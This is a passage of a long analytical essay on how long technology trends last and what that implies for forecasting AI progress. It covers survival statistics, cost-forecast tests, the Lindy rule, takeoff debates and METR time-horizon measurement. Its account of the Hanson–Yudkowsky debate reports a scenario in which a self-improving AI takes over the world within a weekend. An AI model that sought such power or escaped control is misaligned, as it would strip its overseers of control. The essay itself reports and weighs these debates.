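| Over 20 years | 134 | 3 | 2.2% |

Trends ended at the highest rate in their second decade, but much of that peak comes from the way the data were recorded. Three series begin in 1920, and their first rises ended in 1933, 1935 and 1940. If the Depression and the war stopped them, their recorded ages of 13, 15 and 20 reflect only when the data began. The rate for young trends is also artificially low, because the collection contains no rises shorter than five years. If we leave out those three rises and the first five years of all the others, the rates for the first two age groups become about 6% and 7%, which are too close to tell apart. The rate for trends over 20 years old stays low, but it is based on three endings.

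For a seven-year-old trend, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of ending within five years is 17%, almost the same as a constant hazard rate implies. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for the next two years is zero, because no rise in the collection ended at age eight or nine. Twenty-four cases are too few for a precise two-year estimate, though they are enough for a rough one over several years.

Nobody seems to have published a survival analysis of technology trends themselves. *CPU product line lifecycles* (Fisher, 2018) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to Intel and AMD processors introduced between 1971 and 2014, and found that half of the product lines lasted no more than 456 days. Transistor counts kept doubling throughout that period, so a product's lifetime is a poor guide to how long the trend it belongs to will last. *Technological progress and the duration of contribution spans* (Rappa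 and Debackere) studied how long researchers keep contributing to two fields of chemistry. New researchers can replace those who leave, so this doesn't measure how long a field's progress lasts.

### Trends that ran for decades or centuries

Researchers who fit curves to technology data often find long, steady growth. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) examined 28 technological domains, each a group of devices that perform one function using one body of knowledge. An exponential curve fit performance over time well in all 28. The growth rates ranged from 3% to 65% a year, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016). In one domain, the piston engine, the power that a dollar bought rose by about 7% a year between 1896 and 1971, according to *Exploring the relationship between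 technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017).

The mechanical clock improved for even longer. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, found that its accuracy roughly doubled every 30 years for more than five centuries. Early clocks were off by 15 minutes or more a day, while the clock at the US Naval Observatory in 1904 was off by about 0.015 seconds. After the 1920s, electrical clocks and later atomic clocks replaced mechanical ones and were far more accurate. A historian could count this as the end of the trend in mechanical clocks or as an acceleration of the trend in clocks generally.

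*Discovering a Regularity*, by Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), covers 800 years of small arms, from medieval bows to assault rifles. No single property of the 120 or so weapons improved steadily. A longbow of 1180 could shoot five arrows a minute with an effective range of 75 meters, but a handheld gun of 1350 fired once every two minutes with a range of 25 meters. The ball from a Brown Bess musket of 1722 had about twice the energy of a bullet from an M27 rifle of 2008. Kott and colleagues therefore combined four properties into an index,

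f = k × v^a × r^b × m^c × n^d,

where v is the speed of the projectile, r the effective range, m the projectile's mass and n the rate of fire. They fitted the exponents a to d together with a growth curve, so that the index would rise as regularly as possible. It rose at an accelerating rate.

This is weak evidence that technology trends last for centuries, because the index was designed to produce a regular trend. Such a trend is easy to find with four adjustable exponents and an 800-year history of large overall gains. Kott and colleagues leave open whether the index measures performance.

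Computing also has a long record of growth, but not at a steady rate. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six measures of data storage, transmission and processing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a steady exponential for all six because doubling times had been getting shorter. A curve with a continuously rising growth rate and two exponentials joined at a break both fitted better, but there wasn't enough data to choose between them. If any lasting change of rate counts as an ending, these trends either never had a steady rate or ended when progress sped up.

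### What a good fit can hide

A good exponential fit shows that performance rose a great deal over the period, but performance may still have stopped rising for a decade. Suppose a technology improves by a steady percentage for 30 years and then makes no progress for ten. An exponential fitted to all 40 years accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, or 95% if the ten flat years come in the middle. Both figures are higher than the piston engine's, which is 79%.

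Using only record-breaking results can hide a plateau completely. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, define a long-run trend by the records across a whole domain, and Nagy and colleagues also use only the best result to date. This is a sensible way to track the frontier when the data are patchy, but nobody sets records during a plateau. The last point on a chart of airspeed records is from 1976, so the 50 years since then can't pull the fitted line down.

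### Forecasts tested against the past

A better test is to make a forecast using only the earlier data, then compare it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels, transistors, plastics and milk. For each possible starting year, they estimated the rate of change from the six years of data up to that year and extended it up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

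Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock of typical size K. Later years don't cancel the shocks, so a bad year permanently raises the forecaster's best guess of all future costs. The squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the rate wrong, which matters more the further ahead we look.

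| Years ahead | Typical error from 5 yearly changes | Typical error from 16 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.6 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 4.0 K |
| 20 | 10.0 K | 6.7 K |

The errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be mainly because fast and slow years tend to cluster together. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the whole range of errors well. They put the chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Some trends in their data broke, but too rarely and by too little to make the forecasts useless.

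Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, reached a similar conclusion from about 6,000 test forecasts based on Wright's law. They say that most technologies' inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant, but that once a technology has a record of falling costs, its rate of improvement rarely changes. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote both papers and their methods are similar, so neither independently confirms the other.

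Way and colleagues also give an example of forecasters wrongly assuming a slowdown. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Many of the models behind these projections included a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums.

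### Steps and waits

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, marketing and innovation researchers, found much less regular progress. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), they and two statisticians tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale each year. Although they counted any improvement as a step, however small, many technologies went years without one.

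The last column of the table assumes that the waits are memoryless, so that an improvement is equally likely in any year.

| Technology | Average wait for an improvement | Chance that a wait lasts at least five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incandescent lighting | 19.7 years | 78% |
| Gas-discharge lighting | 14.0 years | 70% |
| LED lighting | 3.6 years | 25% |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 years | 22% |
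| Magnetic storage | 1.25 years | 2% |

In magnetic storage, five years without progress would be a strong sign that something had changed, but in gas-discharge lighting it would be normal. According to Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lighting once stagnated for almost 20 years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then regained it after a large improvement. Someone judging the chart by eye 15 years into the stagnation would probably have concluded that the trend had ended.

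Sood and colleagues then used earlier data to forecast the last five years of each series. On a logarithmic scale, the median error across technologies was 0.45 for an exponential, 0.24 for a forecast of no change, and 0.20 for their own model, which predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it. Because these are medians, a forecast of no change scores well when most technologies are between steps, even if it misses large jumps in a few others.

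A technology's design may explain whether its progress is smooth. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a product as a set of connected components. Engineers change a cluster of them at random and keep the change only if it lowers the cluster's total cost. In this model, the number of bottlenecks in the design determines whether costs fall steadily or stay flat for long periods between large drops.

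### Why both groups can be right

A forecaster could record the steam engine's rising efficiency as one trend that lasted over a century, or as several that lasted about a decade each. Lienhard treats it as a single trend, in which efficiency rose about 2.5-fold every 30 years from the early eighteenth century until around 1850. He considers the technology "complete" after that, because materials and the laws of thermodynamics limited further gains. But efficiency kept rising, from about 14% in 1843 to 27% in 1902. The AI Impacts series starts later and has three rises between 1920 and 1960, lasting 13, 5 and 12 years.

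Many of Farmer and Lafond's series are also short, with only 15 or 20 points. Even if trends ended at a rate of 3.9% a year, 54% of 16-year series would contain no ending. Finding many short, steady series is therefore compatible with an average trend lifetime of about 25 years.

The two groups also tend to measure different things. Records for altitude, land speed and the height of structures depend on someone paying for one extreme machine or building, whereas every manufacturer of polyethylene benefits from making it more cheaply. Lienhard left out measures of size, such as the height of buildings, because he doubted that engineers were consistently trying to increase them.

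Finally, plateaus change a forecast less than one might expect. Suppose that progress stops at a rate of 3.9% a year and, once stopped, restarts at 4.8% a year, which matches the average plateau of 21 years. On a logarithmic scale, a trend that is rising today would then make, on average, 92% of its extrapolated progress over the next five years, 85% over ten years and 76% over 20 years. The shortfall would be hard to detect in noisy data at first but clearer later. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although they had fewer data for those horizons.

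An extrapolation can therefore be a good forecast of the next few years even if few trends run for a century without a break. Over several decades, it will be too optimistic on average unless the measured rate already includes past plateaus.

### Famous trends

People remember Moore's law partly because it lasted. They are much less likely to remember a trend that ran for eight years in the 1920s and then stopped, so a list of well-known trends will make trends in general look more durable than they are.

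The effect can be large. Suppose trends end at a constant rate of 4% a year, so they last 25 years on average, and a historian hears only about those that reach 30 years. Those trends will last 55 years on average. If the historian follows 100 of them for another 20 years, about 55 will end. Dividing those endings by all the years of progress, including the first 30 of each trend, gives a hazard rate of 1.3% a year instead of 4%.

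The historian can correct this by counting only the years after each trend's first 30, since a trend that ended sooner wouldn't be on the list. This brings the estimate back to 4%. However, the historian still can't use the list to estimate how likely a trend is to end in its first 30 years.

Researchers also select trends in less obvious ways. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, including the years they went on to forecast. They could therefore have excluded a technology that improved for a decade and then got worse, even though a forecaster at the time would have expected it to keep improving. They report that their main results don't depend on which technologies they include. Lienhard excluded any technology that a few inventions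 could complete, which removes short trends almost by definition.

The AI Impacts collection probably errs in the other direction, because AI Impacts was looking for examples of progress stopping. Its figure of 4% a year is more likely too high than too low for a broad measure such as the cost of a mass-produced good. It may be about right for a record that depends on a few expensive projects.

### Do fast growers slow down?

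Countries' economic growth rates show why it is risky to extrapolate from fast growth. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared countries' growth per person in successive decades from the 1950s to the 2000s and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36. On average, about 30% of the gap between a country's growth rate and the world average carried over into the next decade. The rest disappeared, a pattern called regression to the mean.

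For a country growing at 9% a year in a world that averages 2%, this gives a forecast of

2% + 0.3 × (9% − 2%) = 4.1%.

China was growing at about that pace when Pritchett and Summers wrote, and many official forecasts expected growth of 6% or more to continue for years. Its growth per person averaged a little under 6% over the next decade, above the simple forecast of 4.1% but well below 9%. Pritchett and Summers also found that rapid growth in developing countries tends to end in a sudden drop instead of a gradual decline.

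If technologies behaved like countries, a forecaster should expect a fast-improving technology to lose most of its lead within ten years. How much of the lead lasts depends on how far technologies really differ and how much luck affects a single decade. If V is the variance of their underlying rates, and N is the variance that luck adds over a decade, then the share that carries over is

V/(V + N).

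We can estimate the share roughly from the rates and shocks that Farmer and Lafond list for their 53 technologies, if we assume that each technology's underlying rate stays constant. The share is about 80% for the whole group, but most of the variation comes from DNA sequencing and four kinds of electronic hardware, whose costs fell several times as fast as the rest. Without those five, the share falls to between 20% and 50%, not very different from the figure for countries.

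The answer depends on the comparison. The gap between computer chips and chemicals is large and has lasting causes. Basnet and Magee attribute such gaps to how strongly a technology's components affect each other and how its performance changes with size. Neither is likely to change much in a decade. Pritchett and Summers draw the opposite conclusion about countries. They argue that stable features such as climate or culture don't determine growth, because growth rates don't persist.

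Within a group of similar technologies, though, an unusually good decade is often partly luck. Suppose a chemical's cost has fallen by 12% a year for ten years, while the average for similar chemicals is 6%. If 20% to 50% of that 6-point gap carries over, the best forecast for the next decade is a fall of about 7% to 9% a year. By the strict definition, the 12% trend would have ended, even though the chemical's cost was still falling faster than most others.

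## Which past cases and which starting date to use for AI

In the AI Impacts data, a seven-year-old trend has about a 7.5% chance of ending within two years. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, gets 22% for AI because he uses only the trend's age. He made his case in two essays in May 2026, one about plateaus and one about new kinds of AI. Other writers prefer to compare AI with economic growth, human evolution or electricity.

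### The argument from age

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds in five steps to the claim that AI progress must level off because all exponential growth eventually does.

1. Exponential growth always ends, but not necessarily at the moment when someone is analyzing it.
2. The best way to predict the end is to understand the process behind the growth.
3. Nobody fully understands the process behind AI progress.
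4. Someone who doesn't understand a process should expect it to last about as long again as it already has.
5. AI has been improving rapidly since about 2019, so the default forecast is another seven years.

Alexander concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level of ability. They should say how their model of AI progress differs from existing ones or, if they have no model, explain why they reject the default.

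To show that growth can continue after forecasters expect it to stop, Alexander cites three cases in which they expected a slowdown too early. Few people would dispute his conclusion, but by his own standards the cases prove little. In another Astral Codex Ten essay, he criticized people who argue that AI must be safe because an old panic about coffee proved unfounded. He wrote that anyone who cites false alarms must show that they are more common than warnings people wrongly ignored. His argument about AI therefore depends mostly on the rule in step 4 and the date in step 5.

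### Waiting for a new paradigm

Many people don't worry about AI because they think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and so must be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI, and uses the rule to estimate how far away AGI would then be.

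The transformer, the neural-network design that LLMs use, dates from 2017. If nothing as important has appeared in the nine years since, the chance that an equally important advance will appear within the next x years is x/(9 + x), which is 25% for the next three years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the wait for another advance that big has lasted 16 years, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five more years.

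Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the next paradigm might take longer to find if the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to produce results, since it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which the leading companies have now done.

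Three and five years are at the low end of a very wide range. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and that the next one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls to about 12%.

Alexander's own list of landmarks allows other estimates, if we assume that advances arrive at a constant rate. After the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network he dates to 1967, he lists deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. If only deep learning and transformers are big enough to count, there have been two advances in 59 years, which gives a 10% chance of another within three years. If we start in 2010 and count every later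 landmark, there have been three in 16 years, and the chance is 43%.

The essay also predicts that if scaling stops working, companies will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress will resume from where it stopped. But the rule gives only a 10% chance that a paradigm as important as the transformer arrives within the next year, so if scaling failed today, the pause would probably last much longer than a few months. Alexander expects a short pause because companies have little incentive to look for alternatives while scaling still works. That may be true, but he offers no past case in which an industry found a successor that quickly.

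### How old is AI progress?

The rule is based on a trend's age, and *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* points out that anyone using it must first define what is aging. AI progress is part of several processes that began at different times.

| What is aging | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to reason step by step | 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |
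| Scaling up language models | 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 9 | 18% | 47% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 11% | 62% |
| Exponential progress in computing | 1965 | 61 | 3% | 86% |

These figures are consistent with each other. Researchers could replace today's reasoning training with another method based on deep learning, so the younger process could end while the older one continued. But a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will keep improving has to decide which process's end would stop the improvement.

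We can rule out 1965 as the starting date for the growth of time horizons. With that date, the rule would give the trend an even chance of continuing for another 61 years, but a time horizon of 16 hours that doubled every seven months would exceed the age of the universe in about 25 years.

The argument for starting in 2019 is that METR's series goes back that far, but the start of a data series gives only a trend's minimum age. The same is true of the steam power plants that AI Impacts records from 1920. Alexander himself says that people choose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily" and that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017.

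His wording also suggests a much later starting date. He says the median time until a mysterious trend "changes shape" should equal the time since it last did. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as before. If that was the last change, the trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again within two years. But the next change could be another acceleration. If speed-ups and slowdowns were equally likely, the chance that the next change is a slowdown and comes within two years would be 25%.

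We could also give the five starting dates equal weight, which gives a 21% chance that the trend ends within two years. This is close to Alexander's 22% only by coincidence. Dropping the 2024 date would lower the average to 14%, and dropping the 1965 date would raise it to 25%.

The starting date should therefore depend on the kind of ending in question. Someone asking about any lasting change in the growth rate should start from the last such change, in about 2024. Someone asking whether AI progress will stop altogether has more reason to use a date between 2010 and 2019, because researchers could abandon their newest methods without abandoning deep learning. Those dates give a range of 11% to 22%, which the rule can't narrow further.

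### Who owes a model?

Alexander asks why someone without a model of AI wouldn't accept the rule as a default. One answer is that the rule assumes a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year the longer it has lasted. A forecaster who uses it has therefore already rejected the possibility that AI progress becomes more likely to end as it gets older. People who expect a plateau often have that possibility in mind, as when they say that the easy discoveries are running out.

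This objection is half right. Ord showed that the chance of an ending can fall with age even if every trend wears out, so using the rule doesn't require believing that AI progress never ages. But aging does change the estimate. In the earlier example of trends that wear out but have an unknown typical lifespan, the chance of ending within two years was 53% at age seven. Alexander got 22% by assuming the same ignorance about lifespans but no aging, so a skeptic who thinks AI progress is aging can reject that figure without claiming to know when progress will stop.

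The records of past technologies give a skeptic another reason to reject the rule. This time, though, rejecting it lowers the estimated chance that the trend will end, which undermines the skeptic's own argument about the near future.

Alexander is right that someone who is very confident of a plateau next year should explain why, but by the same rule, so should someone who is confident that progress will continue. If the trend started in 2019, the rule gives it only a 41% chance of lasting ten more years. Its chance of lasting seven more years is 50%, and by then time horizons would have doubled 12 times at the original rate, growing about 4,000-fold. Alexander can therefore cite the rule against someone who says AI will never reach ten times its current horizon, but not to show that AI will reach a million times that horizon.

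Readers of Astral Codex Ten had much the same dispute in the comments. One skeptic wanted believers to compare their forecasts carefully with the many past predictions of doom or new technology that failed. Another reader replied that AI has already advanced from simple chatbots to agents that carry out whole tasks, so the skeptic should explain why progress would stop there. This is a good reason to expect some further progress, but it doesn't show how much to expect.

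### Economic history or the origin of humans

A trend can also end because progress speeds up enormously, and some of the best-known arguments about AI concern this possibility. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog they shared. As Hanson describes Yudkowsky's view, a small project's AI could rewrite its own design and become powerful enough to take over the world, perhaps within a weekend.

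Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, treats the idea that self-improving AI would cause a sudden jump as a claim about economic growth. He counts only three sudden and lasting increases in humanity's growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thinks they provide a "useful if weak data-driven prior". These jumps seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and each spread its gains more equally than the one before. Dozens of other factors have affected growth without causing a jump, so Hanson doubts that self-improving AI would cause one.

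If there were 60 such factors, three jumps would make the base rate 5%. But nobody has a list of the factors, and someone who counted only the most important ones might find six, which would make the base rate 50%.

Yudkowsky objects that anyone can find an analogy to support their view. He calls the result "reference class tennis", and complains of people who say "I'm taking my reference class and going home." He thinks Hanson has settled on the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy. Yudkowsky would rather discuss what would happen if someone built a particular kind of AI. Hanson denies believing in one true analogy. He says he prefers categories that economists have already tested on real problems to categories invented for this debate.

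Hanson's preference is sensible, but economists disagree about what economic history implies. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant points out that growth is much faster today than it was before the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would have precedent. Hanson uses the same history to argue that accelerations are rare.

Yudkowsky also argues from mechanism, without relying on a past case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he asked what would happen to Moore's law if the researchers were minds that ran a million times as fast as ours. Work that takes people 18 months would take such minds 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would still take time, so chips wouldn't double in density every 47 seconds. Still, humans did the research behind every trend in the AI Impacts collection,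 so we can't use those trends to tell how long a steady rate lasts once machines do much of the work.

### Which curve stays smooth?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, later argued the gradual side. He expects growth to speed up, and predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling now takes about 25 years, so annual growth would rise from under 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%.

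Astral Codex Ten lists the comparisons Christiano and Yudkowsky each prefer. Christiano cites chess programs, ships, computers and world output, all of which improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane, Bitcoin, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed the best human Go players.

Yudkowsky's favorite comparison is between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ much less than their effects on the world do. Humans evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal history. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s would be about one year. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make their products useful. They would use any simple change that made an AI much more capable, so they are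 unlikely to leave a large improvement unmade. This seems a good reason to give the comparison less weight, although it doesn't rule out large leaps in AI development.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI's economic effects would grow gradually, not about whether some measure of AI would improve smoothly. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to limit the economic effect of earlier systems, so world output would stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field, and offered to predict revenue, jobs or any benchmark that Yudkowsky cared about.

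Yudkowsky uses a nuclear chain reaction as an analogy for a smooth cause with a sudden effect. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows if the average is 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, 10,000 generations would leave about 45 in the first case and 22 billion in the second, although the averages differ by only 0.2%.

In Christiano's account, the steady trend also ends, though less abruptly. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the old rate would be badly wrong under either view, but only Christiano expects to see the acceleration coming.

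Whether past progress looks smooth depends on what the person charting it chooses to measure. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten concedes that AlphaGo's progress might form a line if we measured only Go at DeepMind, for four of the 54 years that people had worked on computer Go, but argues that anyone can find such a line afterward, so it doesn't help with prediction. Another commenter, the writer Gwern, says that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids" and that a trend continues only because someone finds the next sigmoid. He adds that a language model's average error in predicting text can fall smoothly while the model acquires abilities nobody expected.

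In a later discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's leap to the very small investment in Go before it. He expects smoother progress where companies already spend heavily, because they will have found most of the easy improvements. His reasoning suggests comparing AI in 2026 with semiconductors and other expensive, competitive industries, and giving less weight to inventions by small teams.

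Rob Bensinger, who took part in another of these conversations, doubts that such base rates can settle whether a much better algorithm exists. He argues that it either exists or doesn't, and that we can't tell which from the fact that most innovations have had small effects. That is true, but we can still use a base rate to estimate how surprised we should be if researchers find such an algorithm.

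Events since then somewhat favor Christiano. He predicted that bad coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and they were. He also expected enormous investment, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion on capital projects in 2026. But Yudkowsky had given AI a somewhat higher chance than Christiano did of soon winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. None of this is decisive, because Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth until shortly before the end.

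The two sides forecast the next few years in quite similar ways. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a trend line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. But it objects that nobody knows what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given level.

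### Separating base rates from analogies

People often call all of these comparisons "taking the outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, recommends dropping the phrase. He had once urged people to use the outside view more, but came to think its meaning had expanded so much that people could use it to make almost any method sound respectable.

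Kokotajlo's post opens with someone claiming that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. Kokotajlo thinks this is backward, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases. In a version of the post at the Center on Long-Term Risk, he defines reference class forecasting as calculating a probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations.

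By that definition, the 4% a year from the AI Impacts collection is a reference class forecast. Alexander's 22% isn't, because it comes from the trend's age and involves no counting. Hanson's three jumps are a borderline case, and a comparison with chimpanzees is an analogy. A forecaster who calls all four the outside view hides that only one is based on more than a handful of cases. Kokotajlo's proposal makes it harder to use one method's good record to support another, though it doesn't favor any particular forecast.

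Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined several of these methods to estimate when AGI would arrive. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, his model treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each of which could succeed. A forecaster starts with a rough chance of success, based on classes such as the ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to build, and lowers it after each failure. In a simple version, if the chance in the first year is 1/N, the chance in the next year after n failed years is

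1/(N + n).

When N is 1, this is almost the same as the Lindy rule. A larger N has the same effect as adding years of failure to the age, so the starting date matters less. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 that a forecaster would have given at the start of 2021.

| Information used | Search began in 1956 | Search began in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age only | 20% | 43% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |

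A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* dismisses the method as useless because no event was clearly the first trial. This is less of a problem in the second row of the table, where moving the start by 44 years barely changes the result. But the result then depends heavily on the first-year chance. With the 1956 start, it is 8.9% if that chance is 1 in 100 and 1.5% if it is 1 in 1,000. Once reference classes are added to the rule, the dispute is about which technologies resemble AGI rather than about the starting date.

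Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also counted trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. These figures don't directly predict how long current trends will last. But if each increase in computing power counts as another trial, continued growth produces more trials each year, and a slowdown would postpone AGI.

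A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that because people tend to notice trends late, AGI is probably closer than the length of the search for it suggests. The same reasoning would have made trends that went on for decades look close to their end, so it is better evidence against the rule than for AGI arriving early.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

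In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. They distinguish between better AI methods, products that use them, and the slow change in how people and organizations work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, for reasons similar to those that slowed electricity, one of their main examples. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by just replacing steam engines with electric motors. They also had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working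 hours.

This comparison doesn't predict a plateau in AI capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect time horizons to keep doubling and the economy to change slowly.

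They do suggest that research itself could slow down. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. If that applies to AI, hiring more researchers may not bring the next paradigm as quickly as Alexander expects. But the study covers many academic subjects, and AI companies can test an unpopular idea without waiting for other researchers to cite it.

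In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues reply that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had illustrated why hospitals are cautious with a sepsis detection tool that missed two thirds of cases. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Each side has chosen the kind of adoption that supports its forecast. The statistics are also compatible, since most doctors could consult a chatbot while spending only a small share of their time on it.

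The two sides also disagree about whether past delays show a fixed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to the need for safe testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks the delay reflects how much data current AI needs, and that future AI may need less. This is a reasonable objection to using self-driving cars as a timetable for AI, but it doesn't address the legal and organizational delays that come after a car can drive.

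The AI Futures Project thinks the most important disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It expects this to begin within two to ten years and to make comparisons with electricity irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that even a self-improving AI would face external bottlenecks, such as slow-changing institutions. They say Alexander mostly talks past them in his reply. They also say that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything at once.

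*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to argue against Narayanan and Kapoor, while Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* suggests a third category alongside normal technology and superintelligence. These comparisons may help people think about AI's effects, but neither provides past durations from which to calculate a hazard rate.

The newest evidence comes from a November 2026 assessment, reported by Williams, in which METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. This supports the AI Futures Project's view of research more than its view of adoption. It also weakens forecasts based on older technologies, because their inventors had no such help. The earlier steady trend for Anthropic's models may already have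 ended by speeding up, and a forecaster who chooses October 2025 as the new starting date would have a trend barely a year old.

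## Exponential and S-curve forecasts of AI task length, and what happened

In early 2026, forecasters could choose between two published curves for the growth of AI time horizons. METR's, from March 2025, was an exponential that doubled every seven months. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published an S-curve, fitted to METR's data, with an inflection point that had already passed. METR then measured several newer models, and their horizons were longer than either curve predicted.

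### From task times to a trend

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to make timed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and software scores the results. For each AI, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the AI succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. This curve is also S-shaped, but it describes one AI at one moment and has no bearing on whether progress over time will level off.

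The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times reflect how long a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, would take, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

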